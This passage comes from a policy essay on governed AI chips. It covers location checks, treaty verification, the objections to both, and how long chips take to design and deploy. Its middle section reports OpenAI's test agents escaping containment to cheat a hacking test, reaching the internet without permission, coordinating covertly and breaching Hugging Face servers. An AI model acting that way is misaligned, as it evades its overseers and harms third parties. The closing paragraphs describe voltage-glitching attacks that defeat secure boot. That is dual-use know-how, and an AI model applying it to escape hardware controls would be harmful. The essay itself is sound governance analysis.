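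Even finished devices could not find an undeclared data centre, because a tap records only the traffic on the cable it is attached to. Governments would have to rely on sales records, satellites and informants, and they would miss some chips. In Plan A, 1.5% of chips escape. In a world with 5.2 million AI chips, that would be 78,000, the higher of the two public estimates for the early Gemini model, and the installed base is almost certainly larger than 5.2 million. The owner would still have to bring those chips together and power them in secret, which would give intelligence agencies more chances to notice.

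Monitoring devices also cannot stop a chip from working, so retrofits, unlike renewable chip licences, would leave enforcement to the governments that had signed the treaty. A government that decided to break the treaty could expel the inspectors and remove the taps, and its accelerators would work as well as before. The other side would usefully know at once, but it might not have long to respond. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run at the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about three days. A run a hundred times larger would take nearly ten months.

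## The case against building ahead of a proven need

Sceptics have several reasons for opposing early work on new chips and retrofits. Chip companies and some security specialists doubt that the devices would work safely. Some strategists expect an AI treaty to hurt whichever side complies with it, so they see preparing for one as wasteful or even harmful. Others think governments lack terms they can accept, and that better devices won't solve that problem. It is also unclear which rule the devices would have to enforce.

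### Untested hardware

The engineering dispute is mainly about location verification, which Congress has come closer to requiring than any other mechanism. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

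The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, opposed the bill in March 2026. In a two-paragraph statement, SIA (2026) refused to support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. It warned that rushing complex and costly features into law could undermine global trust in American chips, but did not explain what might be infeasible.

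The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a fuller engineering case, mainly that attackers could exploit the security feature itself. American military, government and business systems use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where those systems are. If the mechanism could also disable a chip, the attacker might be able to shut those systems down.

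The centre's precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen in. A year later, a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the access feature, and only one commercial phone used the chip. Nvidia cites the same case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it calls kill switches and built-in backdoors "single points of failure" and prefers optional software that the customer controls.

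Hardware flaws can also last a long time. The centre points out that older chips could keep a vulnerability after newer designs had removed it. This is a particular problem for features installed years before a crisis, because a mistake made in 2028 could still be in thousands of data centres in 2032.

Location checks may also fail to locate chips reliably. According to the centre, a chip's owner can easily fake a self-reported location, and methods based on reply times are often too unreliable to give a precise location. Some data centres have no internet connection, so an outside server could not time a reply from them. Even an accurate location does not show who is using the chip. A server in Singapore might belong to Google's cloud business or to a Chinese shell company training a model.

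The mechanisms would also need extra components, electricity and processing. If they slowed each chip by 2%, the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster would lose the computing power of 2,000 chips.

Foreign buyers might respond to a mandate by buying from other suppliers. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their products as free of tracking. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator has already summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, partly because American politicians had called for tracking devices. If Flynn is right, a mandate meant to shorten the lead time could lengthen it, because fewer of the world's new chips would be governed.

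Supporters have good answers to objections about location checks. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, would have required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also counts on-site audits as a security mechanism, so the Commerce Department could accept a method that added nothing to the chip.

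The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies that modern GPUs can already prove their configuration to a remote party, so a location check would need only a software update. Nvidia has called such an update "technically feasible to develop". Its representatives reportedly told a cosponsor of the bill the same thing in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

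The bill does not require a kill switch either. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft leaves performance throttling and usage reporting to a feasibility study, though CSIS shares the worry about trust. Sen. Tom Cotton's office concedes that no tool is foolproof. A tool may not need to be foolproof against smugglers, because catching half of the diverted shipments would still make smuggling much less profitable. A government relying on a treaty would want a tool that catches far more than half of the violations.

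These answers are much weaker for secure meters and off-switches, and putting such unproven features in every new chip now would be reckless. That is a reason to delay a mandate, as Ansari advises, but a poor reason to delay research, since the features will stay untested until somebody pays for the tests.

### Treaties that bind one side

The strategic objection would apply even if every device worked. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American companies would obey a treaty because the law would make them, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own side did not. China is also behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. Dodge and Hochberg put the likelihood that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

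They add that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing email without any change that an inspector could see. (According to a note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the authors edited it.) R Street likewise finds no equivalent in AI of naval tonnage, the measure that governments used to limit battleships in the 1920s.

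That comparison comes from the first of R Street's two historical warnings. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit battleship construction. Japan abandoned the system in 1934 and began building freely, after the others had organised their navies around the limits. The second warning concerns the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while the countries that complied held back.

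If these are the right precedents, preparing verification hardware could do harm by making a bad agreement look safe enough to sign. R Street already fears that officials will negotiate a bad agreement because it would look like an achievement at a summit.

But verification would have helped with only some of these failures. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, published in War on the Rocks, that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification regime, so the Soviet case is better evidence of what happens without verification than with it. Japan left its treaty openly, which no monitor could have prevented. If chips had renewable licences, a country might have more to lose by leaving, provided that it could not make its own chips. Dodge and Hochberg's example of the Treaty of Versailles is the hardest to answer. Other governments knew that Germany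 was violating it and lacked the will to respond, so better detection would have changed little.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also seems to need some of the same hardware. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced technology through strict export controls, including controls on "the chips already in the wild". They complain that current enforcement is lax, and cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025 over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. To control chips after their sale, a government would probably need some way to locate them. The United States could impose location checks, and perhaps licences, without China's consent or any treaty.

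If Beijing would always gain by cheating, as the objection assumes, that defeats the case for building devices that are useful only under a treaty, such as mutually inspected network taps. The assumption is plausible when the danger is falling behind a rival, but less so after a disaster like the one in the Harris brothers' scenario, because a government that feared losing control of its own next model would have a reason to stop training it. Nobody can know in advance whether China's leaders would think that way, so the objection lowers the expected value of preparing for a treaty, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero.

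### Terms both sides could accept

Friedman argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A rests on a mistaken assumption that Washington and Beijing would accept the same bargain because both want to avoid disaster. In his view, the plan would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions that Washington would be most likely to reject. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. His argument does not assume that China would cheat. He concludes that verification "cannot create a bargaining range" when one side finds the distribution of benefits unacceptable.

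A bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to having no deal. Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how many months of its lead the United States may keep. If Washington insists on at least six and Beijing will allow at most three, no deal is possible, and perfect monitoring would not change either number.

Now suppose Washington needs only three months and Beijing will allow six. Both would accept a lead between three and six months. But if Washington fears that China could gain four months by cheating undetected, it will ask for seven, and Beijing will refuse. Monitoring that cut the possible gain to one month would lower Washington's demand to four and make a deal possible again. Friedman is right about the first case, but advocates of early building are relying on the second.

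Daley adds that monitoring also has a downside for the country being inspected. If China thought the devices would expose secrets worth three months of lead, it would allow the United States only three months instead of six. The United States would still need four, so the deal would fail again, this time because of the monitoring.

The secrets could leak from data that looks harmless. According to Daley, a series of summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected government also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from the stored records. It will therefore tend to restrict access, and the remaining doubt makes demands for more intrusive checks more likely.

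Even with better instruments, governments must still decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. Opponents of the ban could also point to a real way to cheat, which was to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. An AI treaty would probably face the same kind of argument over every imaginable way to hide a training run.

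Neither Friedman nor Daley concludes that governments should wait. Friedman calls verification research a sensible investment. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. His is a strong argument against equipping 99% of the world's AI computing for a grand bargain that may never come. Plan A's authors individually give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening. If it did happen, their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2% to 8% chance that the agreement happens and survives a decade without serious impairment.

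Daley wants companies, government agencies and independent scientists to begin joint tests before treaty positions harden. He also requires "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what a device collected, kept and disclosed. The optical splitters that Cankaya suggests fitting to a network tap's outgoing cables are a step toward this. For nuclear testing, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley thinks there isn't that much time for AI.

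### The wrong rule

Even if two governments wanted a deal, engineers could not be sure years in advance what it would prohibit. Leaders might want to locate every accelerator after a theft of chips, or to limit the size of the next training run after a dangerous one. A location check would be nearly useless for limiting training runs, and a usage meter would not find stolen chips.

The best-known candidate, a limit on training, may also become outdated. Daley defends it as a near-term measure because large training runs are fairly visible. But newer "reasoning" models can gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question, and a meter designed to detect training runs would not detect this.

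*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that Plan A has detailed arrangements for making computing visible but no procedure for deciding which uses to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think it is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents threaten each other until Xi agrees to one. If they had allowed continual learning, devices built to confirm that a model never changes would have reported every permitted system as a violation. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency followed by case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the status quo. That may be true, but it gives a chip designer very little basis for deciding what to build.

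The risk of building the wrong feature matters more when the mistake would be expensive. The Institute for Progress's prototype programme would cost about $30 million in total. If the world spent $100 billion a year on AI chips, a mandatory built-in feature that reduced their performance by 1% would waste about $1 billion every year. A one-in-ten chance of having the right feature might easily justify the prototype programme but not the mandate.

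Engineers could avoid choosing a rule by making the device programmable through updates, like the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose. But this would strengthen some of the other objections, because attackers would gain more from taking control of the updates and buyers would have to trust whoever issued them. The same critique of Plan A warns that monitoring nearly all AI use could give governments access to almost everything people do with AI. The plan's author answered that the plan would still work if companies retained no data from a much larger share of that use.

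If work on the chips waits until the rule is clear, it may not start until the crisis begins, and the chips would then be 51 months late in the illustrative timetable. Uncertainty about the rule is therefore a reason to begin with the parts that many rules would need, such as secure keys, enclosures that reveal tampering and ways to inspect a data centre without exposing its secrets. A reliable register of who owns the largest clusters would help to enforce almost any rule, and governments could compile one without changing any chips.

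## How much notice an AI crisis would give

Waiting for the rule to become clear is safe only if a crisis leaves enough time to build hardware governance afterwards. The illustrative timetable assumes 24 months of warning, with governments taking nine of those months to decide. Both numbers are guesses, but they can be checked against 2026, which brought a warning shot, several capability jumps and an election in which AI was a major issue.

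### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had escaped a closed test environment and were looking for a way to cheat on the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

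On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out an intrusion. The company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI's investigators identified the source on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced it the next day. The public therefore learned the source ten days after the attack began.

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI now accepts that some of these early signs could have led to a faster response.

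There was some notice, but it did not reach the people who could have used it. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Outside evaluators working inside the company, or a legal duty to report near misses, might have recovered those six weeks. Six weeks would have been plenty of time to stop a test, but it is far shorter than the 66 months in the governed-chip timetable.

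### What governments and companies did next

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The lead sponsors of three state AI laws used the same term in September, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The main public events came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
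|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack (public on 21 July) | 9 |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | 17 |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | 63 |
| 25 September | The United States announces an AI incident channel with China | 76 |
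| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord | 80 |
| 4 December | No binding federal limit on AI development exists | 146 |

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" prompted the Institute for Progress's verification report. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked only for the tools to carry out a slowdown if one ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They argued that no company could realistically slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

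Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. One was the attack. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised to do the same.

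The two governments did much less. According to an opinion article in The Brussels Times, the September summit produced an "incident line" for AI emergencies but no agreement to slow down. Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering. Four days after the US announced the line, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

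Most of the efforts in the table had causes besides the attack. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, which Beijing later confirmed (South China Morning Post, 2026). On the day OpenAI admitted its role, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described preparations for talks that the two sides must have begun planning earlier. The employees' letter is mainly about automated AI research. The attack probably made all these efforts more urgent, and it may explain why the summit produced a channel for incidents in particular.

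### The decision delay so far

By early December, Congress had passed no law limiting the development of frontier AI. *United States*, Tam's late-November survey of the rules, lists the accord as voluntary and the federal bills as not yet law. A California law in force since the start of 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act already provides for model evaluation and incident reporting. These duties are binding, but none of them limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may improve it.

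Measured from 21 July, when the public learned who was responsible, the decision delay had reached four and a half months by 4 December, with no binding decision yet. The nine-month assumption would hold only if one came by 21 April 2027. The new Congress convenes in January, so it would have less than four months to pass a law and get it signed or override a veto.

Even that would bind only one country. Asia Society estimated in June 2026 that a US-China safety process would take one to two years, which would put a result between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The result might not include a binding limit, since Asia Society expects technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. The process is slow because expertise and authority are held by different bodies. In the United States, CAISI, the government's AI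 evaluation body, knows most about testing models but cannot block a release, while the security agencies have more authority but less testing experience. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days, and officials reportedly told the center in June to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. An earlier dialogue opened in Geneva in May 2024 and ended with the change of administration.

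The executive branch can move faster when it already has the legal power to act. The Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic published the model's safety documentation in June, and Asia Society was discussing the order that same month. The order restricted who could use the model and did not limit what Anthropic could build next, but it shows that a decision can take weeks or less when no new law is needed.

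Some of the pending bills would create such a power for development itself. The FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress passed it before the next crisis, the American part of the decision delay could fall from months to days, though China would still have to make its own decision.

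### How long until something worse

Amodei's essay gives one of the few explicit estimates of how soon a much more damaging incident could follow. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behave as badly as OpenAI's but are more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

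That means between March and September 2027, counting from his essay. The warning time from 21 July would be roughly 8 to 14 months, well short of the 24 months in the illustrative timetable. A nine-month decision delay would leave at most five months to act, and the decision could come a month too late. Governed chips would be 61 to 67 months late. Amodei thinks slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. Even with two extra years and a finished chip design, the chips would be at least 19 months late.

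Amodei is describing when such damage might become possible, not predicting that it will happen, and he gives no calculation for the dates. He also has commercial interests in the outcome, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as the Brussels Times article points out, a slowdown that included China would preserve American companies' lead. He may still be right, and he knows more than most people about what unreleased models can do. But one executive's worry is weak evidence for any particular warning time.

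### Notice from capability jumps

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. This gave the public 95 days' notice of the risk of AI hacking before the attack on Hugging Face. In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up classified testing of models with advanced hacking skills. Asia Society's briefing explains that companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release.

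AI capabilities can jump abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 3 September, less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). More than half of that rise came after 24 July, when Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%.

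Both scores in that comparison were measured with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that included memory features designed by OpenAI. A government evaluator who tested the model with the wrong harness could therefore badly underestimate its abilities.

OpenAI's own rating of hacking risk is closer to what a government would want to know than skill at unfamiliar games, which is not itself dangerous. That rating also rose quickly. In February, OpenAI released a model that it treated as "High" risk as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was "Critical" (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began giving customers access on 3 September, 27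 days after the first public hint, with restrictions on the most dangerous functions. The July attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a danger can begin before any launch date.

A longer trend might give earlier notice than individual jumps. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are near four months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time.

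Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and a team needs 18 months to develop a governed chip. The horizon would double 18 / 4 = 4.5 times during the project, growing by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. If models could handle 16-hour tasks at the start, they could handle tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, by the end. Designers would be building safeguards for systems very different from those they knew when they began.

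The factor depends heavily on the doubling time, ranging from about 7 at 196 days to about 71 at 89 days. Over the full 66-month lead time, a four-month doubling gives a factor of more than 90,000, which would turn the 16-hour task into one that takes a person over 700 years of full-time work. That figure is not credible, because by then either the trend will have broken or the measure will have stopped being meaningful.

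METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and Claude Mythos Preview already reached at least that level in the spring. In March, METR corrected its method and cut the results for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which may be far too low for real work but enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, so the same horizon can imply very different dangers.

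Researchers also disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down. It could accelerate if AI systems do more of the research, as Amodei believes it has since the summer. Yet Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026, close to its earlier rate of 14 or 15. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Extrapolating the current rate is itself a disputed forecast, so planners should probably prepare for a wide range of rates.

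### Political shocks without an AI incident

Legislators respond to what voters care about and to who holds power, and both can change while the evidence about AI stays the same. In the first quarter of 2026, well before the July attack, local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion, according to the Brussels Times article. Many people were worried about their electricity bills. This opposition creates support for restrictions on AI companies among people who may never have thought about rogue agents. A scandal over chip exports could similarly build support for location checks.

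In an exit poll from November's midterm elections, cited by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and the Democrats won majorities in Congress. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sen. Bernie Sanders intends to revive the bill to ban superintelligence in January, after introducing it with Rep. Greg Casar in September.

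Unlike most shocks, an election has a date everyone knows in advance, which makes preparation easier but can also cause delay. A news briefing republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that many senior Democrats privately saw no advantage in proposing frontier AI legislation until the next Congress, when they expected to hold the House. On that reasoning, the attack came at a bad time of year, and some of the four and a half months of delay was due more to the calendar than to a lack of concern.

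A shock also may not help the measure that safety researchers want. Voters who object to a data centre may be satisfied when a developer pays for its own electricity. Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown, can still veto whatever the new majorities pass. If Congress did mandate governed chips, say in March 2027, and work began at once, the 66 months would end in September 2032.

### Do warning shots change policy?

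The Harris brothers expect a deadly enough incident to bring Trump and Xi to an agreement. OpenAI and the state legislators speak of warning shots because they too think people can learn from a smaller disaster in time to prevent a larger one. Amodei offers himself as an example. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, and he cites the attack as one of two things that convinced him to call for slower progress.

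Others doubt that governments will respond in the same way. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto grants that the summer's hacks made the danger real and that industry leaders had backed Amodei, but he notes that Trump and Beijing had both refused and concludes that a slowdown "ain't happening". Asia Society argued in a briefing written before the attack that AI will have no "Trinity Moment" like the first nuclear test in 1945, when a single explosion showed governments what they were dealing with. AI develops through constant software updates at private companies, and its risks spread across many fields, so there may be no single event that makes Washington and Beijing take them seriously at the same time.

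Companies and policymakers also have strong incentives to carry on. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that both groups fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Harmless incidents do not remove these incentives and may even lead people to think that escaped agents are a manageable problem.

What happened after July fits part of each view. Within weeks, the attack had clearly changed what industry leaders were willing to say in public. It is less clear whether they support binding rules. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, independent tests and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October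 that would override some state laws and narrow the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported his criticism and that of Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who thinks Amodei's limits are too weak. One of those limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, which would add at most three months per generation of models.

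Four and a half months is also too short to show that the sceptics are right, since Congress often takes years to pass major legislation. Even the Cuban Missile Crisis, which brought Washington and Moscow close to nuclear war, took about nine months to produce a treaty. The July attack is good evidence that a harmless incident does not produce binding limits within a few months. Because it injured nobody, it provides very little evidence about what would follow an incident that kills thousands of people.

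### Forecasts that allow longer notice

Many experts expect the most dangerous systems to arrive much later than Amodei fears. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would likely arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predictions, in 2047. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. OpenAI, meanwhile, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

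In the table, the July attack counts as the first clear signal, and each date is when restraint must take effect. The table compares the time between them, minus nine months of decision delay, with the 66-month lead time. It assumes no head start or blunt measures and uses the middle of the year for the 2047 and 2050 forecasts.

| Source of the date | Date | Warning time | Time left to act | Governed chips |
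|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's swarm | March–September 2027 | 8–14 months | −1 to 5 months | 61–67 months late |
| OpenAI's research target | March 2028 | 20 months | 11 months | 55 months late |
| Metaculus | October 2032 | 75 months | 66 months | Just in time |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | 21 years | About 20 years | About 15 years early |
| Experts | 2050 | 24 years | About 23 years | About 18 years early |

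If the decision took one to two years instead of nine months, the chips would also be 3 to 15 months late for the Metaculus date. The later forecasts may also put AGI too late. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before the summer's advances, and has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Restraint might also be needed long before a system meets such a demanding definition of AGI, since a system could do enormous damage by hacking while still being bad at legal work.

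The long warning times in the table also depend on treating the July 2026 attack as a clear signal. If most leaders dismiss it as a laboratory accident and the next clear signal comes a year before a disaster in 2047, governments will have had only 12 months of warning, even though they had two decades to build the chips.

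## How long governed chips take to design, standardise and field

The 66-month lead time in these comparisons comes from an estimate that is almost three years old. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could make the existing technology secure enough with 18 months to four years of serious technical work. According to Ansari, the same study estimated that sufficiently widespread deployment would take another four years, for a total of five and a half years (66 months) to eight years.

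If the companies had started at once, the fastest programme would have finished development in July 2025 and deployment in July 2029. But in April 2026 Ansari still listed secure meters and off-switches among ideas without working prototypes. The CNAS figures therefore indicate only how long the work would take and can't be used to predict a completion date.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a newer estimate of one to four years to add the features to all leading accelerator designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones from frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. In the illustrative crisis, where governments have 15 months left to act, the chips would be 29 to 80 months late.

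The one-to-four-year figure is rough because Nvidia does not publish its design timetables, and Petrie and Aarne rely partly on reports that a major change takes three years from design to rollout. Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS study, so the similar totals do not independently confirm each other. Both estimates count from when chipmakers begin serious work, so they exclude any time that governments spend persuading or compelling them.

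### The stages of the work

A new chip feature has to go through eight stages, and only some of them can overlap.

| Stage | What happens | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Governments and engineers decide what the chip must prove or prevent, and which attackers it must resist | At once |
| Design and verification | Engineers design the circuits and simulate them to find errors | When the main functions are settled |
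| Tape-out | The designer sends the final layout to the factory | After verification |
| Fabrication | The factory makes the first chips | After tape-out |
| Security testing | Skilled attackers try to defeat the feature | On prototypes during design, on the real chip after fabrication |
| Standardisation | Vendors agree on common interfaces and states agree on who controls the feature | During design, except for anything fixed in the silicon |
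| Volume production | Factories make the chip in large numbers | After the first chips pass their tests |
| Replacement | Governed chips become most of the installed base | With the first deliveries |

The published estimates give a combined estimate of one to four years for the technical work before replacement. Petrie and Aarne give the most detailed breakdown, in a plan for a research team outside the chip companies, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million. They allow 2 to 10 person-years for an enclosure that reveals tampering, and 12 to 44 for studying existing processors and designing a new one. Software that records exactly what a cluster computes would take about 24 person-years. Automatic checks on those records would take 4 person-years for basic rules and at least 10 more for sophisticated ones.

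These figures add up to between 42 and roughly 92 person-years. Thirty people could do the work in 17 months to three years if it divided perfectly among them, which it probably would not. Each project needs results from an earlier one, but the teams could start at the same time. For example, the people writing the checks could practise on workload records from PyTorch, a common AI programming tool, before the new processor existed.

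Suppose specification takes 6 months, design and verification 15, tape-out and fabrication 6, security testing 6, and the start of volume production 3. I chose these hypothetical durations to add up to the three years reported for a major change. The total would be 48 months if the United States and China spent a year agreeing on a standard before work began, but it could stay at 36 if they negotiated while engineers designed the chip.

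If testers found a flaw in the finished circuits, three months of redesign, six of fabrication and six of testing would add 15 months, which is all the time available in the illustrative crisis. If the flaw were in updatable firmware, engineers could fix it without making another chip.

Standardisation has barely begun. CNAS wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to lead a government working group and publish standards and reference designs. It also wanted Washington to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which are important to the chip supply chain. In May 2026, NIST published an initial draft of *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), which covers confidential computing, the use of sealed parts of a processor to protect data. That technology could support workload attestation, but the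 draft is about protecting data in the cloud, not verifying a treaty.

### Firmware on chips already in service

The quickest option is to reprogram security hardware already in chips. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly have 10 to 40 small processors on each main chip, separate from the circuits that do the AI calculations. One of them can access almost everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. New firmware could make such a processor enforce a renewable operating licence.

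Two existing protections would make this firmware hard to replace. With secure boot, the chip checks the firmware's digital signature every time it starts and refuses any firmware the manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an older signed version that did not require a licence.

However, an attacker with physical access to the chip may be able to defeat secure boot. The usual method is to load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. If the timing is right and the chip has no defence against this "glitching", it accepts the altered firmware.

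Ansari divides attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and governments. Firmware is best suited to defending against commercial actors, who would mostly look for weaknesses in the software. A non-state group could afford the equipment for voltage attacks, and a government could do much more.

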